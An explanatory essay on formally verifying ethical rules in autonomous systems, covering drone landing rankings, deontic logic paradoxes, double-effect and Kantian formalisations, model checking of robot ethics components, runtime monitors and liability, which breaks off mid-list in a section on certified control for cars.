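# Formal Verification of Ethical Constraints in Autonomous Systems and the Attribution of Liability

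## What does it mean to prove that a machine obeys an ethical rule?

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers apply it mostly to safety and reliability. Since the 2010s, a smaller group of researchers has also applied it to ethical and legal rules for machines that act with little or no human supervision. This matters to lawyers and insurers because a proof that such a machine kept to its rules may affect who has to pay when it harms someone.

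*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The researchers worked out the case after talking to a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The aircraft's route planner offers three places to land: a field under overhead power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road. All three would break the rule that keeps aircraft above 500 feet. People expect a human pilot to disregard the rules of the air when life is at stake. To get the same behaviour from software, the researchers scored each possible wrong by severity: 5 for hitting people, 4 for damaging critical infrastructure, 3 for hitting objects on the ground, 2 for flying too low, and 1 for damaging the aircraft itself. The program compares the gravest wrongs first, which rules out the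 field with people. The road and the power lines both score a 4, but the power lines add a 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

One good landing is a single observation, whereas a proof would establish that whenever the program picks a plan that involves some wrong, every other plan open to it involves a wrong at least as grave. Dennis and colleagues proved a statement of this form for a companion scenario, a near-collision in the air. Such a proof covers the program's choices, but it does not guarantee that nobody will get hurt or show that 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 was the right ranking.

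### The parts of a verification claim

The *system* is the physical aircraft with its engine, cameras, autopilot and decision software. The *formal model* is the mathematical description that the proof is about, and it covers far less, perhaps only the decision software and the messages that reach it. The *specification* is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, here the ranking and the instruction to choose the least bad plan. A *property* is one logical sentence, drawn from the specification, that the verifier checks. The *assumptions* are the conditions that the proof relies on but does not establish. For the aircraft, these include that the planner labels each plan with the wrongs it risks, that the sensors can distinguish an empty road from a busy one, and that the designer foresaw every phase of flight in which the program would have to choose.

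Before any mathematics can start, someone must translate the real machine into a model and the informal requirement into a formal specification, as *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) sets out for aviation. Translation can change what a rule covers. For example, one rule of the air forbids an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) formalises this as a requirement that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance. The "agent" is the decision-making program, and a "belief" is an entry in its memory. The formula therefore relates two memory entries, whereas the original rule concerns an aircraft and a control tower. If the radio software misread a refusal as a clearance, the aircraft could taxi without permission and still satisfy the formula.

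Once the translations are in place, there are two standard ways to proceed, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the usual notation for both. In the deductive form, the verifier writes the description of the system as a formula, $\psi_S$, and derives from it the property $\varphi$:

$$\vdash \psi_S \Rightarrow \varphi$$

For the aircraft, $\psi_S$ might state that the program never picks a plan when another available plan ranks higher. Given how the ranking works, the proof takes a few lines and holds for any number of plans. The hard part is showing that the actual code satisfies $\psi_S$.

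In the other form the verifier builds a model $M$ that defines all the possible executions of the system, and software searches through them for a violation:

$$M \models \varphi$$

This method is called model checking. Dennis and Fisher describe a version of the landing problem with an empty field as a fourth option. Each of the four sites may or may not be available, so the checker has to try the program in all sixteen combinations. If the property fails in any of them, the software returns the execution that violated it as a counterexample, which is often the most useful result of a verification attempt. In both forms of verification, the conclusion applies to $\psi_S$ or $M$, not to the aircraft itself.

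### The right system and the right rule

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification is the right one. A program can pass verification and fail validation, and Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work.

The designers were building software for a smart home that could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. They based its ethics on the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. It accepts an action only if the bad consequences are unintended, at least one good consequence is intended, the good outweighs the bad, and the bad is not the means to the good. The designers assigned a value of +10 to people's safety and −1 to burning lights, because of the electricity used. In a fire at night, lighting the house and evacuating it totals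 +9, so doing both seems to be the right choice.

The software would not evacuate people because they needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on carried a negative value, so a bad consequence was the means to a good one, which the principle forbids however small the bad is. The software applied the principle exactly as its designers had formalised it, and a proof that it did so would have succeeded.

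Dennis and Fisher offer the smart home as a counterexample to some engineers' view that such a system is correct by construction, and needs no further checking, if the people affected can read and sign off its values and priorities. In this toy case, each entry in the model looks sensible by itself and the trouble comes only from how the entries combine, so a householder reading the list would probably have approved it. The designers could not at first agree on a repair, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a later effect of the lights being on, which takes it out of the causal chain.

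Formal tools can also help with validation. A verifier can write a scenario in which the right answer is clear, such as "in a fire the house always chooses to evacuate, by day or by night", and check that the system gives that answer in every variation. Dennis and Fisher count the landing check as an example of this, since it tested whether the aircraft would use the public road only when it had no empty field. These checks use the same software as ordinary verification, but they compare the system's behaviour with a human judgement about a particular situation. They cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to write.

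### Which machines the proofs concern

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters into them. A machine has *ethical impact* if it helps or harms people, whether or not anyone meant it to, as when a watch gets its owner to appointments on time. A machine is *implicitly ethical* if its designers have built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security, as with a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. An *explicitly ethical* machine can process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. *Full moral agents* have consciousness, intentionality and free will as well; the standard example is a normal adult human.

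Proofs of ethical behaviour concern both implicitly and explicitly ethical machines. Dennis and Fisher write about the explicit kind, which includes the aircraft because it carries a ranking of wrongs and uses it in flight. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicitly ethical, meaning that their designers impose constraints and the machines do no moral reasoning of their own. A verifier can check that an implicitly ethical machine's behaviour stays within its constraints, and can also check the reasoning behind each choice if the machine is explicitly ethical. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between the two kinds may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

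A watch has no ethical rule for a verifier to check until somebody writes one. At the other extreme is a full moral agent, which Dennis and Fisher understand as one that can decide its own criteria of right and wrong. Such an agent could discard a specification that others had written. They report that most experts think no existing computer system comes close to this. They conclude that the onus is on the developer or deployer to make sure the machine reasons ethically, and a lawyer would also start with them.

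### Why testing falls short

Much of the interest in proof has focused on autonomous systems that classify people, drive vehicles or select targets. Designers test these systems, but it is unclear how much a finite set of tests can show.

Software that classifies people is used to help decide who gets a loan and to score defendants' risk of reoffending. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites work that applied automated theorem proving to both uses. Suppose the rule is that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, must get the same decision. Past records rarely contain such a pair. A tester can invent pairs, but a form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, so the tests may miss the cases where the software treats people unfairly.

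Fatal car accidents are rare, so it takes a lot of driving to show that autonomous cars are safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death in every hundred million miles. A fleet of autonomous cars would then have to drive about three hundred million miles without a death before its maker could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it does no worse. After a substantial change to the software, those miles might no longer be good evidence. A count of accidents may also be the wrong measure. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that aviation judges autopilots by accidents per mile flown, and they suggest that for other machines the severity of the harm and the number of people involved should count as well.

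Weapons are hard to test under the conditions that matter most. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", a module that vetoes an attack if it would break the law of war. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the case studies for the governor supplied the necessary information about the target in advance. Such trials test the veto but not the identification of the target. An enemy also has a strong incentive to create situations that the testers never tried. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, explains that hard constraints appeal to designers here because a single breach would have extremely serious consequences, so they want mathematical certainty that the system will never reach the forbidden state. He adds that some principles of the law of war, such as proportionality,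 are very hard to turn into constraints.

Proof does not replace testing. Charisi and colleagues consider a full proof unrealistic for a complete, complex system, and observe that tests, though less exhaustive, can cover many more scenarios. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. Engineers formalised and checked 20 requirements for the arm, but experiments on a physical testbed exposed gaps between what had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the equipment could do. The same workshop report calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved issue.

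### What was guaranteed and what was assumed

Relating proof to liability requires three legal terms. *Negligence* is liability for harm that a person or firm causes by failing to take reasonable care, and the injured party normally has to show that failure. *Strict liability* applies even to those who took every sensible precaution. A *product defect* is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that leaves a product less safe than people are entitled to expect. In a defect claim, courts mainly examine the state of the product rather than the conduct of the people behind it, which is the focus in negligence.

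These terms apply to verification because a proof separates what its author guaranteed from what its author assumed. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that nobody can model the real world exactly, so the verifier should prove that the program chooses correctly given its beliefs, and should treat the accuracy of those beliefs as a separate problem. Their example is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The proof holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble. If the verifier also assumes that the sensors detect anyone who is there, it follows that either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty. This result is stronger, but someone has to be able to vouch for the added assumption.

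Fisher, Dennis and Webster call an agent "innocent" if it caused danger only because its beliefs were inaccurate. The term is acceptable as a description of software, but it would do little to settle liability in court, where the next question would be who let the software act on a false belief.

Suppose the aircraft comes down in a field that its software had recorded as empty, and injures a walker. The guarantee has held, because *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) claims only that the agent picks, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". An assumption about the sensors failed, so investigators would look at the designer who relied on them, the supplier who rated them, and perhaps the operator who flew at dusk when the manual specified daylight. Now suppose that the software had recorded the walker, could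 have chosen an empty road, and chose the field anyway. In this case the guarantee has failed, because the model did not match the code, someone changed the code afterwards, or the proof was wrong. Nallur describes any departure from a verified property as an engineering mistake, which points to the designer unless the operator had altered the software. Charisi and colleagues expect liability to be split among manufacturers, operators and the environment. A proof cannot determine the shares, but it leaves a written list of assumptions, and an investigator can ask who was responsible for each.

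## How is an ethical rule written so that it can be checked?

A verifier can only check rules written in a formal language, and the choice of language can change what a rule requires. Researchers have written ethical rules as statements of duty, ranked lists of wrongs to avoid, and tests of how an action brings about its effects.

### Duties that arise from broken duties

Deontic logic is ordinary logic with added operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Logicians usually start from obligation, write $Op$ for "it ought to be that $p$", and define prohibition and permission from it:

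$$Fp = O\neg p \qquad\qquad Pp = \neg O\neg p$$

Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Leibniz already used these definitions. The most studied system, standard deontic logic, adds that if $p$ ought to be the case, and it ought to be that $p$ implies $q$, then $q$ ought to be the case. It also rules out conflicting obligations, so $Op$ ("$p$ is obligatory") and $O\neg p$ cannot both hold.

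These principles fail on an ordinary kind of case, in which one duty arises only because somebody has broken another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a promise to help a friend on Friday, when you will be seeing her on Saturday anyway. Let $k$ stand for keeping the promise and $a$ for apologising on Saturday. Four statements all seem true:

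- You ought to keep the promise: $Ok$.
- It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise: $O(k \to \neg a)$.
- If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise: $\neg k \to Oa$.
- You do not keep it: $\neg k$.

The first two sentences imply $O\neg a$, a duty not to apologise, while the last two imply $Oa$, a duty to apologise. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both duties, so it treats the four sentences as a contradiction even though they are compatible.

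Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, found the same pattern in European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully and erase any data it has processed unlawfully. They added a contract requiring the company to keep lawfully processed data, and the fact that it had processed Peter's data unlawfully. When they encoded these statements in standard deontic logic, a theorem prover found a contradiction within a few milliseconds. It also proved that there was a duty to kill Mary, who appears in the file only as a name. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that a system complies with its rules, so a proof of compliance with such a specification would be worthless.

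Dropping the principle against conflicts helps little. Both duties about the apology still follow, and in every logic in the standard system's family, a single such conflict makes everything obligatory. A more promising repair changes how conditional duties are written. In a *dyadic* logic, $O(q/p)$ means that $q$ holds in the best of the situations in which $p$ holds. In the best situations where the company has already broken the law, it erases the data, even though none of those situations is best overall. Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote the data protection rules in one such logic, Åqvist's system E. The software now found the rules consistent and produced a counterexample showing that the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

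The drawback of this repair is that a conditional duty no longer turns into a plain one as soon as its condition comes true. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty for logics that, like system E, rank situations from better to worse. The company, however, needs to know whether to erase Peter's file today.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have tried to supply the missing step by separating ideal duties from actual ones. Your ideal duty is to keep your promise and not apologise, but once you have settled on breaking it, your actual duty is to apologise. Each duty has its own operator, so the two do not contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that Carmo and Jones leave it unclear which duty should guide action.

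Their latest axioms have a more technical problem. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, imagines a student who can get an A, B, C, D or F. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A; if it is C or D, it ought to be C. In either case it ought to be "A or C", and the axioms allow the two cases to be merged, so given any grade from A to D, it ought to be A or C. Now suppose the student cannot get an A. "A or C" is still possible, so it remains obligatory. A C is now the only way to satisfy it, so the student has a duty to get a C even though a B is available. Kjos-Hanssen checked the argument in the proof assistant Lean, so the fault lies in the axioms rather than in his reasoning.

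*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) presents a logic and tests it on the "gentle murder" paradox, in which an agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must kill gently. Killing gently is still killing, so an agent that kills has both a duty to kill and a duty not to. The logic accepts both duties once the agent has violated one of them, and treats them as a contradiction only before that. It also covers duties with deadlines, such as keeping a condition true until a set time or making it true at least once before then, and existing solvers can run it.

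Benzmüller and colleagues expect the question of which deontic logic is most suitable to stay open for quite some time, and they built their software so that users can swap one logic for another. The choice of logic is therefore part of the specification. Even when every rule is right, an unsuitable logic can produce an absurd duty, so designers need to test both the logic and the rules on cases with known answers.

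Whoever writes the rules must also anticipate exceptions and write rules for them. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), you ought not to kill a dog called Fido, but if he is attacking a child, you ought to.

### Ranking the rules

Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, computer scientists in Bremen, try to do without written exceptions. In *Formal Raising*, which appeared in October 2026, they give each ethical property a priority and let a program compare the actions open to it. Their illustrative list puts protection of life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. For each property $i$, $v_i(a)$ is 1 if action $a$ violates it and 0 if it does not. The program counts the violations at each priority level $\Pi$:

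$$V_\Pi(a) = \sum_{i:\,\pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a)$$

The comparison of two actions starts at the highest level and works down to the first level where their numbers of violations differ. The action with fewer violations at that level is preferred, even if it has more at lower levels.

Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates protection of life, and lying violates truthfulness. The program lies because protection of life, at level 100, has the higher priority. It does so without a written exception for lies that protect a life, and without either property referring to the other. It also records the lie as a violation, which a written exception would have hidden. A hospital or legislature that cares more about privacy can change one number without changing the rest of the program.

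The scheme also works after a duty has been broken. Once you have broken your promise, every action still available shares that violation, so it no longer affects the comparison, and the choice depends on whatever else is on the list, such as making amends.

The numbers express only an order, so 100 does not mean twice as important as 50. No quantity of lies or broken confidences can outweigh one violation at the level of life. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* instead gives each norm a weight and minimises the total, so many small wrongs can add up to more than a large one. Either choice will look wrong in some cases. A less obvious problem with Drechsler and Plump's version is that it counts violated properties, not the people affected. An action that endangers one person and an action that endangers fifty each violate protection of life once. If the first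 also involves a lie and the two are otherwise equal, the program will choose the second.

The designer can mark rules that should never be overridden as hard constraints. The program checks these before it considers priorities, and rejects an action that breaks one whenever another action does not. Drechsler and Plump give the example of a ban on discrimination, which they set against a minor inconvenience. But the check ignores how serious the competing concern is. The program would reject a discriminatory action that saved a life if the alternative was a non-discriminatory action that led to a death, so the designer who marks a rule as hard ranks it above everything else on the list, including life. If every available action breaks a hard constraint, the program reports that none is admissible.

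The program also reports a tie when two actions have the same number of violations at every level. A person can then choose between them, add a property, or let a non-ethical consideration such as cost decide. Drechsler and Plump argue that breaking the tie arbitrarily would give a false impression of ethical certainty. Ties also help the designer find missing properties, because a tie between two actions that everybody would consider ethically different means that a property is missing. But not every missing property produces a tie. In the case of the fifty people, the lie had broken the tie, so the program had none to report.

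Many rules concern the order of events and not a single act, for example that authorisation must come before any dangerous action. Temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "next" and "until", can express these:

$$\text{always}\,(\text{dangerous action} \rightarrow \text{authorised})$$

Drechsler and Plump propose checking such formulas over whole sequences of actions and ranking the sequences in the same way. Like the aircraft's ranking of wrongs, the scheme needs labels supplied from outside. For instance, whether a chatbot's emotional appeal counts as manipulation is decided before the comparison begins.

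### Bad means and good ends

A ranking of wrongs takes no account of how an action leads to its results. For the principle of double effect this is the main question, since it separates harm that someone uses as a means from harm that comes about as a side effect. Martin Mose Bentzen turned the principle into formal conditions in 2016, so that asking whether an action is permitted becomes a matter of working out whether a formula is true. The smart home of Dennis and Fisher, which refused to evacuate people from a fire at night, used a version of his conditions. Let $u$ be the value that the designers have assigned to an action or consequence, with zero where they have assigned none. An action is permissible if:

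1. the action itself does not have a negative value;
2. none of its intended consequences has a negative value;
3. at least one intended consequence has a positive value;
4. nothing with a negative value is a cause of anything good;
5. the values of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The fourth condition needs a definition of "cause". The software uses a but-for test: $x$ causes $y$, written $x \leadsto y$, if both happen and $y$ would not have happened had $x$ been switched off with everything else left in place. The condition then reads

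$$\forall x, y:\ (x \leadsto y \,\wedge\, u(x) < 0) \Rightarrow u(y) < 0$$

which is slightly stricter than the wording above, because it lets a bad event cause nothing except other bad events.

The designers gave the house a few common-sense mechanisms. The lights are on if the house switches them on. People can see if the lights are on or it is day. They leave if the house calls an evacuation and they can see, and they are safe if they leave or there is no danger. With the values given earlier, lighting the house and calling the evacuation has a total value of +9, which satisfies condition 5. To apply condition 4, the software switches the lights off in the model and follows the mechanisms, which show that nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights, valued at −1, are therefore a cause of safety, valued at +10, so condition 4 forbids the action.

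The house's three other options also fail, because condition 5 requires more than 0. Doing nothing comes to 0, calling an evacuation in the dark comes to 0, and switching on the lights alone comes to −1. So the principle permits no option at night, not even doing nothing.

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to condition 4, but their simplified model would also fail conditions 2 and 3 because of how it records intentions. It breaks condition 2 by listing the lights being on as an intended consequence of switching them on, and it cannot satisfy condition 3 because it does not list safety as an intended consequence of anything. Their preferred repair, which moves the cost of electricity to a later effect of the lights, fixes conditions 2 and 4. To satisfy condition 3, someone would still have to specify that evacuation is intended to keep people safe.

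To find the fault before signing off the list, householders would have had to follow a chain of four mechanisms and know that condition 4 ignores the size of the harm. Even the designers had not fully understood condition 4. A plain-English version of the model would not have helped much. A daytime demonstration would also have missed the fault, since nobody needs the lights then and condition 4 would not forbid anything because of them. Householders would have noticed the fault at once if someone had shown them what the house does in a fire at night.

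The older doctrine would not have led to this result. It concerns morally grave harms such as causing a death, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The formal version considers only whether a number is positive or negative, so the same ban covers the loss of a unit of electricity and the loss of a human life. A designer could restrict condition 4 to harms above some threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold. The designer could also change the principle. The software library behind the smart home's reasoner, described in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), can apply several principles to situations in one common format. A utilitarian rule that picks the highest total would choose the evacuation, at +9.

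Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, offer a rival formalisation that engineers can also add on top of an existing system to check it. The system can be a neural network, as long as it exposes a few parameters of its model. This condition may be hard to meet because the test depends on what the system intends.

### A test without a list of wrongs

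In each of these methods, a person writes down in advance what counts as wrong or how bad it is. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid this by formalising Kant's rule that you should act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow. The input is a *maxim*, an action and the purpose behind it. The program checks whether a contradiction arises if the agent acts on the maxim in a world where everyone with that purpose acts the same way. If one does, the maxim is impermissible.

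In Olson's first example, Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The program needs three background facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wanted travel money lied to get it, nobody would believe Karli, and her promise would not get her the money. This contradicts her assumption, in acting on her maxim, that the promise will work. The contradiction follows without a premise that lying is wrong.

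Because the test depends on the purpose of an act, it can also separate surgery from a knife attack. The maxim of cutting a willing patient to save her life passes because the cutting would still serve that purpose if every surgeon did it. A plain rule against causing harm would need an exception for surgery.

The result depends heavily on the background facts, though. Under the third, a single false promise anywhere destroys belief in all promises. Karli's own lie would therefore produce the contradiction, even without the imagined world in which everyone lies. Olson accepts that promising survives occasional breaches and that the usual "all" and "some" of logic cannot express this. The result also depends on how the act is described. If Karli murders a rival for a job and the maxim says only that she "destroys a collection of cells", the program may permit it. Olson concludes that the method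 reduces the need to write in moral intuitions but may not remove it. A designer who uses it has fewer wrongs to list but must defend a set of claims about how people behave.

### Whose answer is the right one?

A more basic objection is that people disagree about what is right, so there is no correct specification to write. Dennis and Fisher take this objection seriously and cite the trolley problems of the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Small changes in how the story is told greatly change how people judge it, and people do not generally agree on many of the answers. If nobody can say what the machine should do, it is hard to see what a proof of ethical behaviour could establish.

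Drechsler and Plump reply that a proof always depends on a declared policy and a model of the world. Two institutions may run the same program with different lists of priorities and get different decisions, and anyone who reads the lists can find where they differ. Formal tools can then work out what each list implies and where it gives no answer. This reply seems right, though limited. Trolley problems are also easy to overemphasize. Nobody thinks a house should leave people in the dark during a fire, and a verifier can check many such cases without settling any dilemma.

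But under this reply, the theorem is no longer about ethics. It establishes that the machine follows its policy, and it would hold equally well for a bad policy. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that chose its tasks by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from a short story and have well-known shortcomings. Verification showed that whenever the robot picked a task that broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, every other task broke the first or the second. This result did not depend on whether Asimov's laws are good. The smart home shows a second limit of the reply, since its own designers misread its policy even though it was open to inspection.

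It matters who writes the policy. Drechsler and Plump treat part of this as a security question and allow only authenticated people to change the priorities. They also imagine language models drafting formal properties from policy documents for human experts to approve. These measures control who can edit the policy, but they do not settle who is entitled to decide its contents. Benzmüller and colleagues describe another smart home, in which each stakeholder brings a separate set of norms and a program looks for an agreement when the norms clash. This could work in a household, where most of the people at risk can take part, but people underneath an aircraft or on the pavement beside a self-driving car have usually not agreed to any policy.

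For this reason, neither the designer nor the customer should settle the ranking alone. Legislators and regulators, who at least answer to the public, should decide on the rules that protect outsiders. Operators can rank what the law leaves open, and users can adjust whatever affects only themselves. The designer should translate these choices and show each group their consequences in particular situations before anyone signs. Some systems will keep learning their users' values after that. Dennis and Fisher suggest that these systems should re-check themselves against standard scenarios and flag any learned preference that conflicts with them. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) uses model checking to verify that a system still respects its stakeholders' key values when a new context changes its rules.

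## Which methods can show that a system follows its rules?

The right method depends mainly on how the system makes decisions. A symbolic system uses rules that programmers wrote and people can read. A learned system, such as a neural network, uses a large set of numbers adjusted to fit its training data, and nobody can read rules from those numbers. Farrell and colleagues call the choice between them a compromise because symbolic systems are often easier to verify, while learned systems usually handle large problems better. The first proofs about ethical choices concerned symbolic programs.

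### Searching every state of a decision-maker

A program makes the high-level decisions for Dennis and colleagues' uncrewed aircraft. It keeps lists of beliefs, goals and intentions, and repeatedly reads the sensors, updates its beliefs, picks a plan and carries out a step. In normal flight, it picks from plans that comply with the rules of the air. It ranks ethical violations only after those plans have run out or failed and a separate planner has supplied new ones.

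The ranking comes from an *ethical policy*, which is a list of principles with an order. The aircraft has four, which protect people ($f_1$), animals ($f_2$), the aircraft itself ($f_3$) and property ($f_4$). Dennis and Fisher write the order as

$$f_4 > f_3 > f_2 > f_1$$

In this notation, a higher-ranked principle is less serious to violate, so property comes first and people last. Landing in the field with people violates $f_1$, landing on the road or in the field with power lines violates $f_4$, and landing in the empty field violates nothing. The general policy therefore ranks the road and the field with power lines equally, and the aircraft needs the finer scores for low-fuel landings to choose between them. Those scores also depart from the general order by treating damage to infrastructure as more serious than damage to the aircraft. A designer could defend that, since a broken power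 line may hurt people.

To cover all sixteen combinations of landing sites, the researchers replaced the planner with a stand-in that could offer any of them. The model checker runs the program and supplies an input whenever the program needs one. When the run ends, or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last input and supplies a different one. It tests the property throughout and finishes when no untried input remains.

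The near-collision took more work. Another aircraft approaches head on, and turning right, as the rules of the air require, fails to shake it off. The planner then offers a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule; a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft; and an emergency landing, which risks that as well as low flying and hitting objects on the ground. In the stand-in world the intruder could appear or vanish at any point, so the checker covered every order in which plans might fail. Dennis and colleagues verified four formulas, one for each wrong. The one for the gravest wrong amounts to

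$$\text{always}\,(\text{chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft} \rightarrow \text{every untried plan does too})$$

where both sides refer to the program's beliefs. Each formula took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer, and the model had 54 states.

Proving these four formulas does not show that the aircraft always picks the least bad plan. If the left turn has failed, both remaining plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the emergency landing also involves two further wrongs, so returning to base is better. A program that chose the landing would still satisfy all four formulas. The researchers mention that further formulas of the same kind can establish that the program always chooses the least bad plan.

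A ranking is also easy to get backwards. In another of their scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The description scores damage to the aircraft itself at 1 and hitting a manned aircraft at 4, with higher numbers for graver wrongs, and the aircraft turns left. The program printed alongside reverses these scores, so by the same rule it would continue into the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the listing. But a proof that the program always picks the plan with the least grave wrongs, as scored, would succeed for either version, and only a scenario with a known answer would expose the mistake.

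### A separate component that vets the options

Designers can also put the ethics in a component, separate from the main program, that filters the robot's options. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verifies one such component, called a consequence engine. It simulates each available action and scores the outcome for everyone involved: 0 for safe, 4 for a collision, 10 for falling into a hole. It keeps the actions least bad for humans and, among those, the ones least bad for the robot.

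The engine first ran in a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. A second tool calculated that one human never fell and the other fell about 72 per cent of the time.

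The researchers then took the engine out of the grid and gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes (the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, or the robot in a collision), which makes 65,536 cases across the four actions. In every case, the engine selected an action that put the human in the hole only if all the other actions did so too.

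The engine followed its rule perfectly, but one of the humans still fell in most of the time. The fault lay in how the robot chose among the actions that the engine allowed. Its first move always took it to a far corner, the safe point nearest its goal, and from there it could not reach the second human. The engine allowed this move because it evaluates only one action ahead. A proof about the ethical component therefore does not apply to the whole robot.

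In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified the ethical component of a physical robot. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played a human walking towards a dangerous object. If all of the other robot's existing options would let the "human" get too close, a planner added three points where the robot could step into the human's path. The component then compared the options by Asimov's laws, in order: how close the human would get to danger, how well the robot would obey its command, and how close the robot itself would get to danger. In the trials, the robot walked up to the dangerous object when told to, but if it needed to intercept the human, it ignored the command at first.

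An earlier version combined these considerations into a single weighted score. The team dropped the score partly because arbitrary numbers make the search enormous or even infinite. Each comparison under the laws now has only three possible results (the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal), so the checker can try them all. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states, and checking each law took between 43 and 52 seconds.

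With three tasks, the team stopped the checker after a week without a result. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if task 1 beats task 2 and task 2 beats task 3, task 1 also beats task 3. With this assumption, the search finished, covering 1,708,076 states and taking between 64 and 76 hours for each law. The main drawback of model checking is this growth in the number of states. One extra task multiplied it by more than 1,400, even though the assumption had removed many cases.

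The robot needs the assumption too. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, no task is best, so the component selects nothing. Without the assumption, the checker quickly found such a cycle. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances cannot produce one.

They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. In their trials, however, the component compared five tasks (walking to either of two objects or to any of the three interception points), which the model checking does not cover. A deductive proof could probably cover any number of tasks, because the component only compares them in pairs.

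### Checking while the system runs

A *runtime monitor* checks each action or state as it occurs and can block or replace an action. Because it examines only the current run, it avoids the explosion of cases. Bremner and colleagues cite a method that uses one written statement of the assumptions twice, first to build the model checker's model of the world and later as a monitor that can react if the real world violates them. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker. In the space debris capture project, monitors detected faults that engineers had deliberately introduced.

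Some monitors are complete controllers. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a second one that uses the simpler control laws of the 747 to keep the aircraft within the older design's limits. The Simplex architecture generalises this idea. Designers work out the states from which a simple, thoroughly checked controller can always recover, and the system switches to that controller at the edge of that region. The main controller can then be as complex as the designers like, and may contain neural networks.

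*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that this works less well for cars because perception is harder than control. A monitor that relies on the car's perception will make the same mistakes, and one with separate perception has to tell a snowflake from a motorcycle. A rule simple enough to verify will either brake for snow or miss the motorcycle.

Their solution is to make the main controller justify each action to a small checker. The controller takes the readings from a laser scanner and uses any algorithm it likes to discard the ones that come from snow. It then submits a certificate, which contains the proposed action and a selection of the original readings. The scanner signs its readings digitally, so the controller can leave some out but cannot invent any. Before the car may drive on, the monitor checks that:

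- every reading comes from at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the readings extend to the edges of the lane;
- the gaps between neighbouring readings stay below a set limit.

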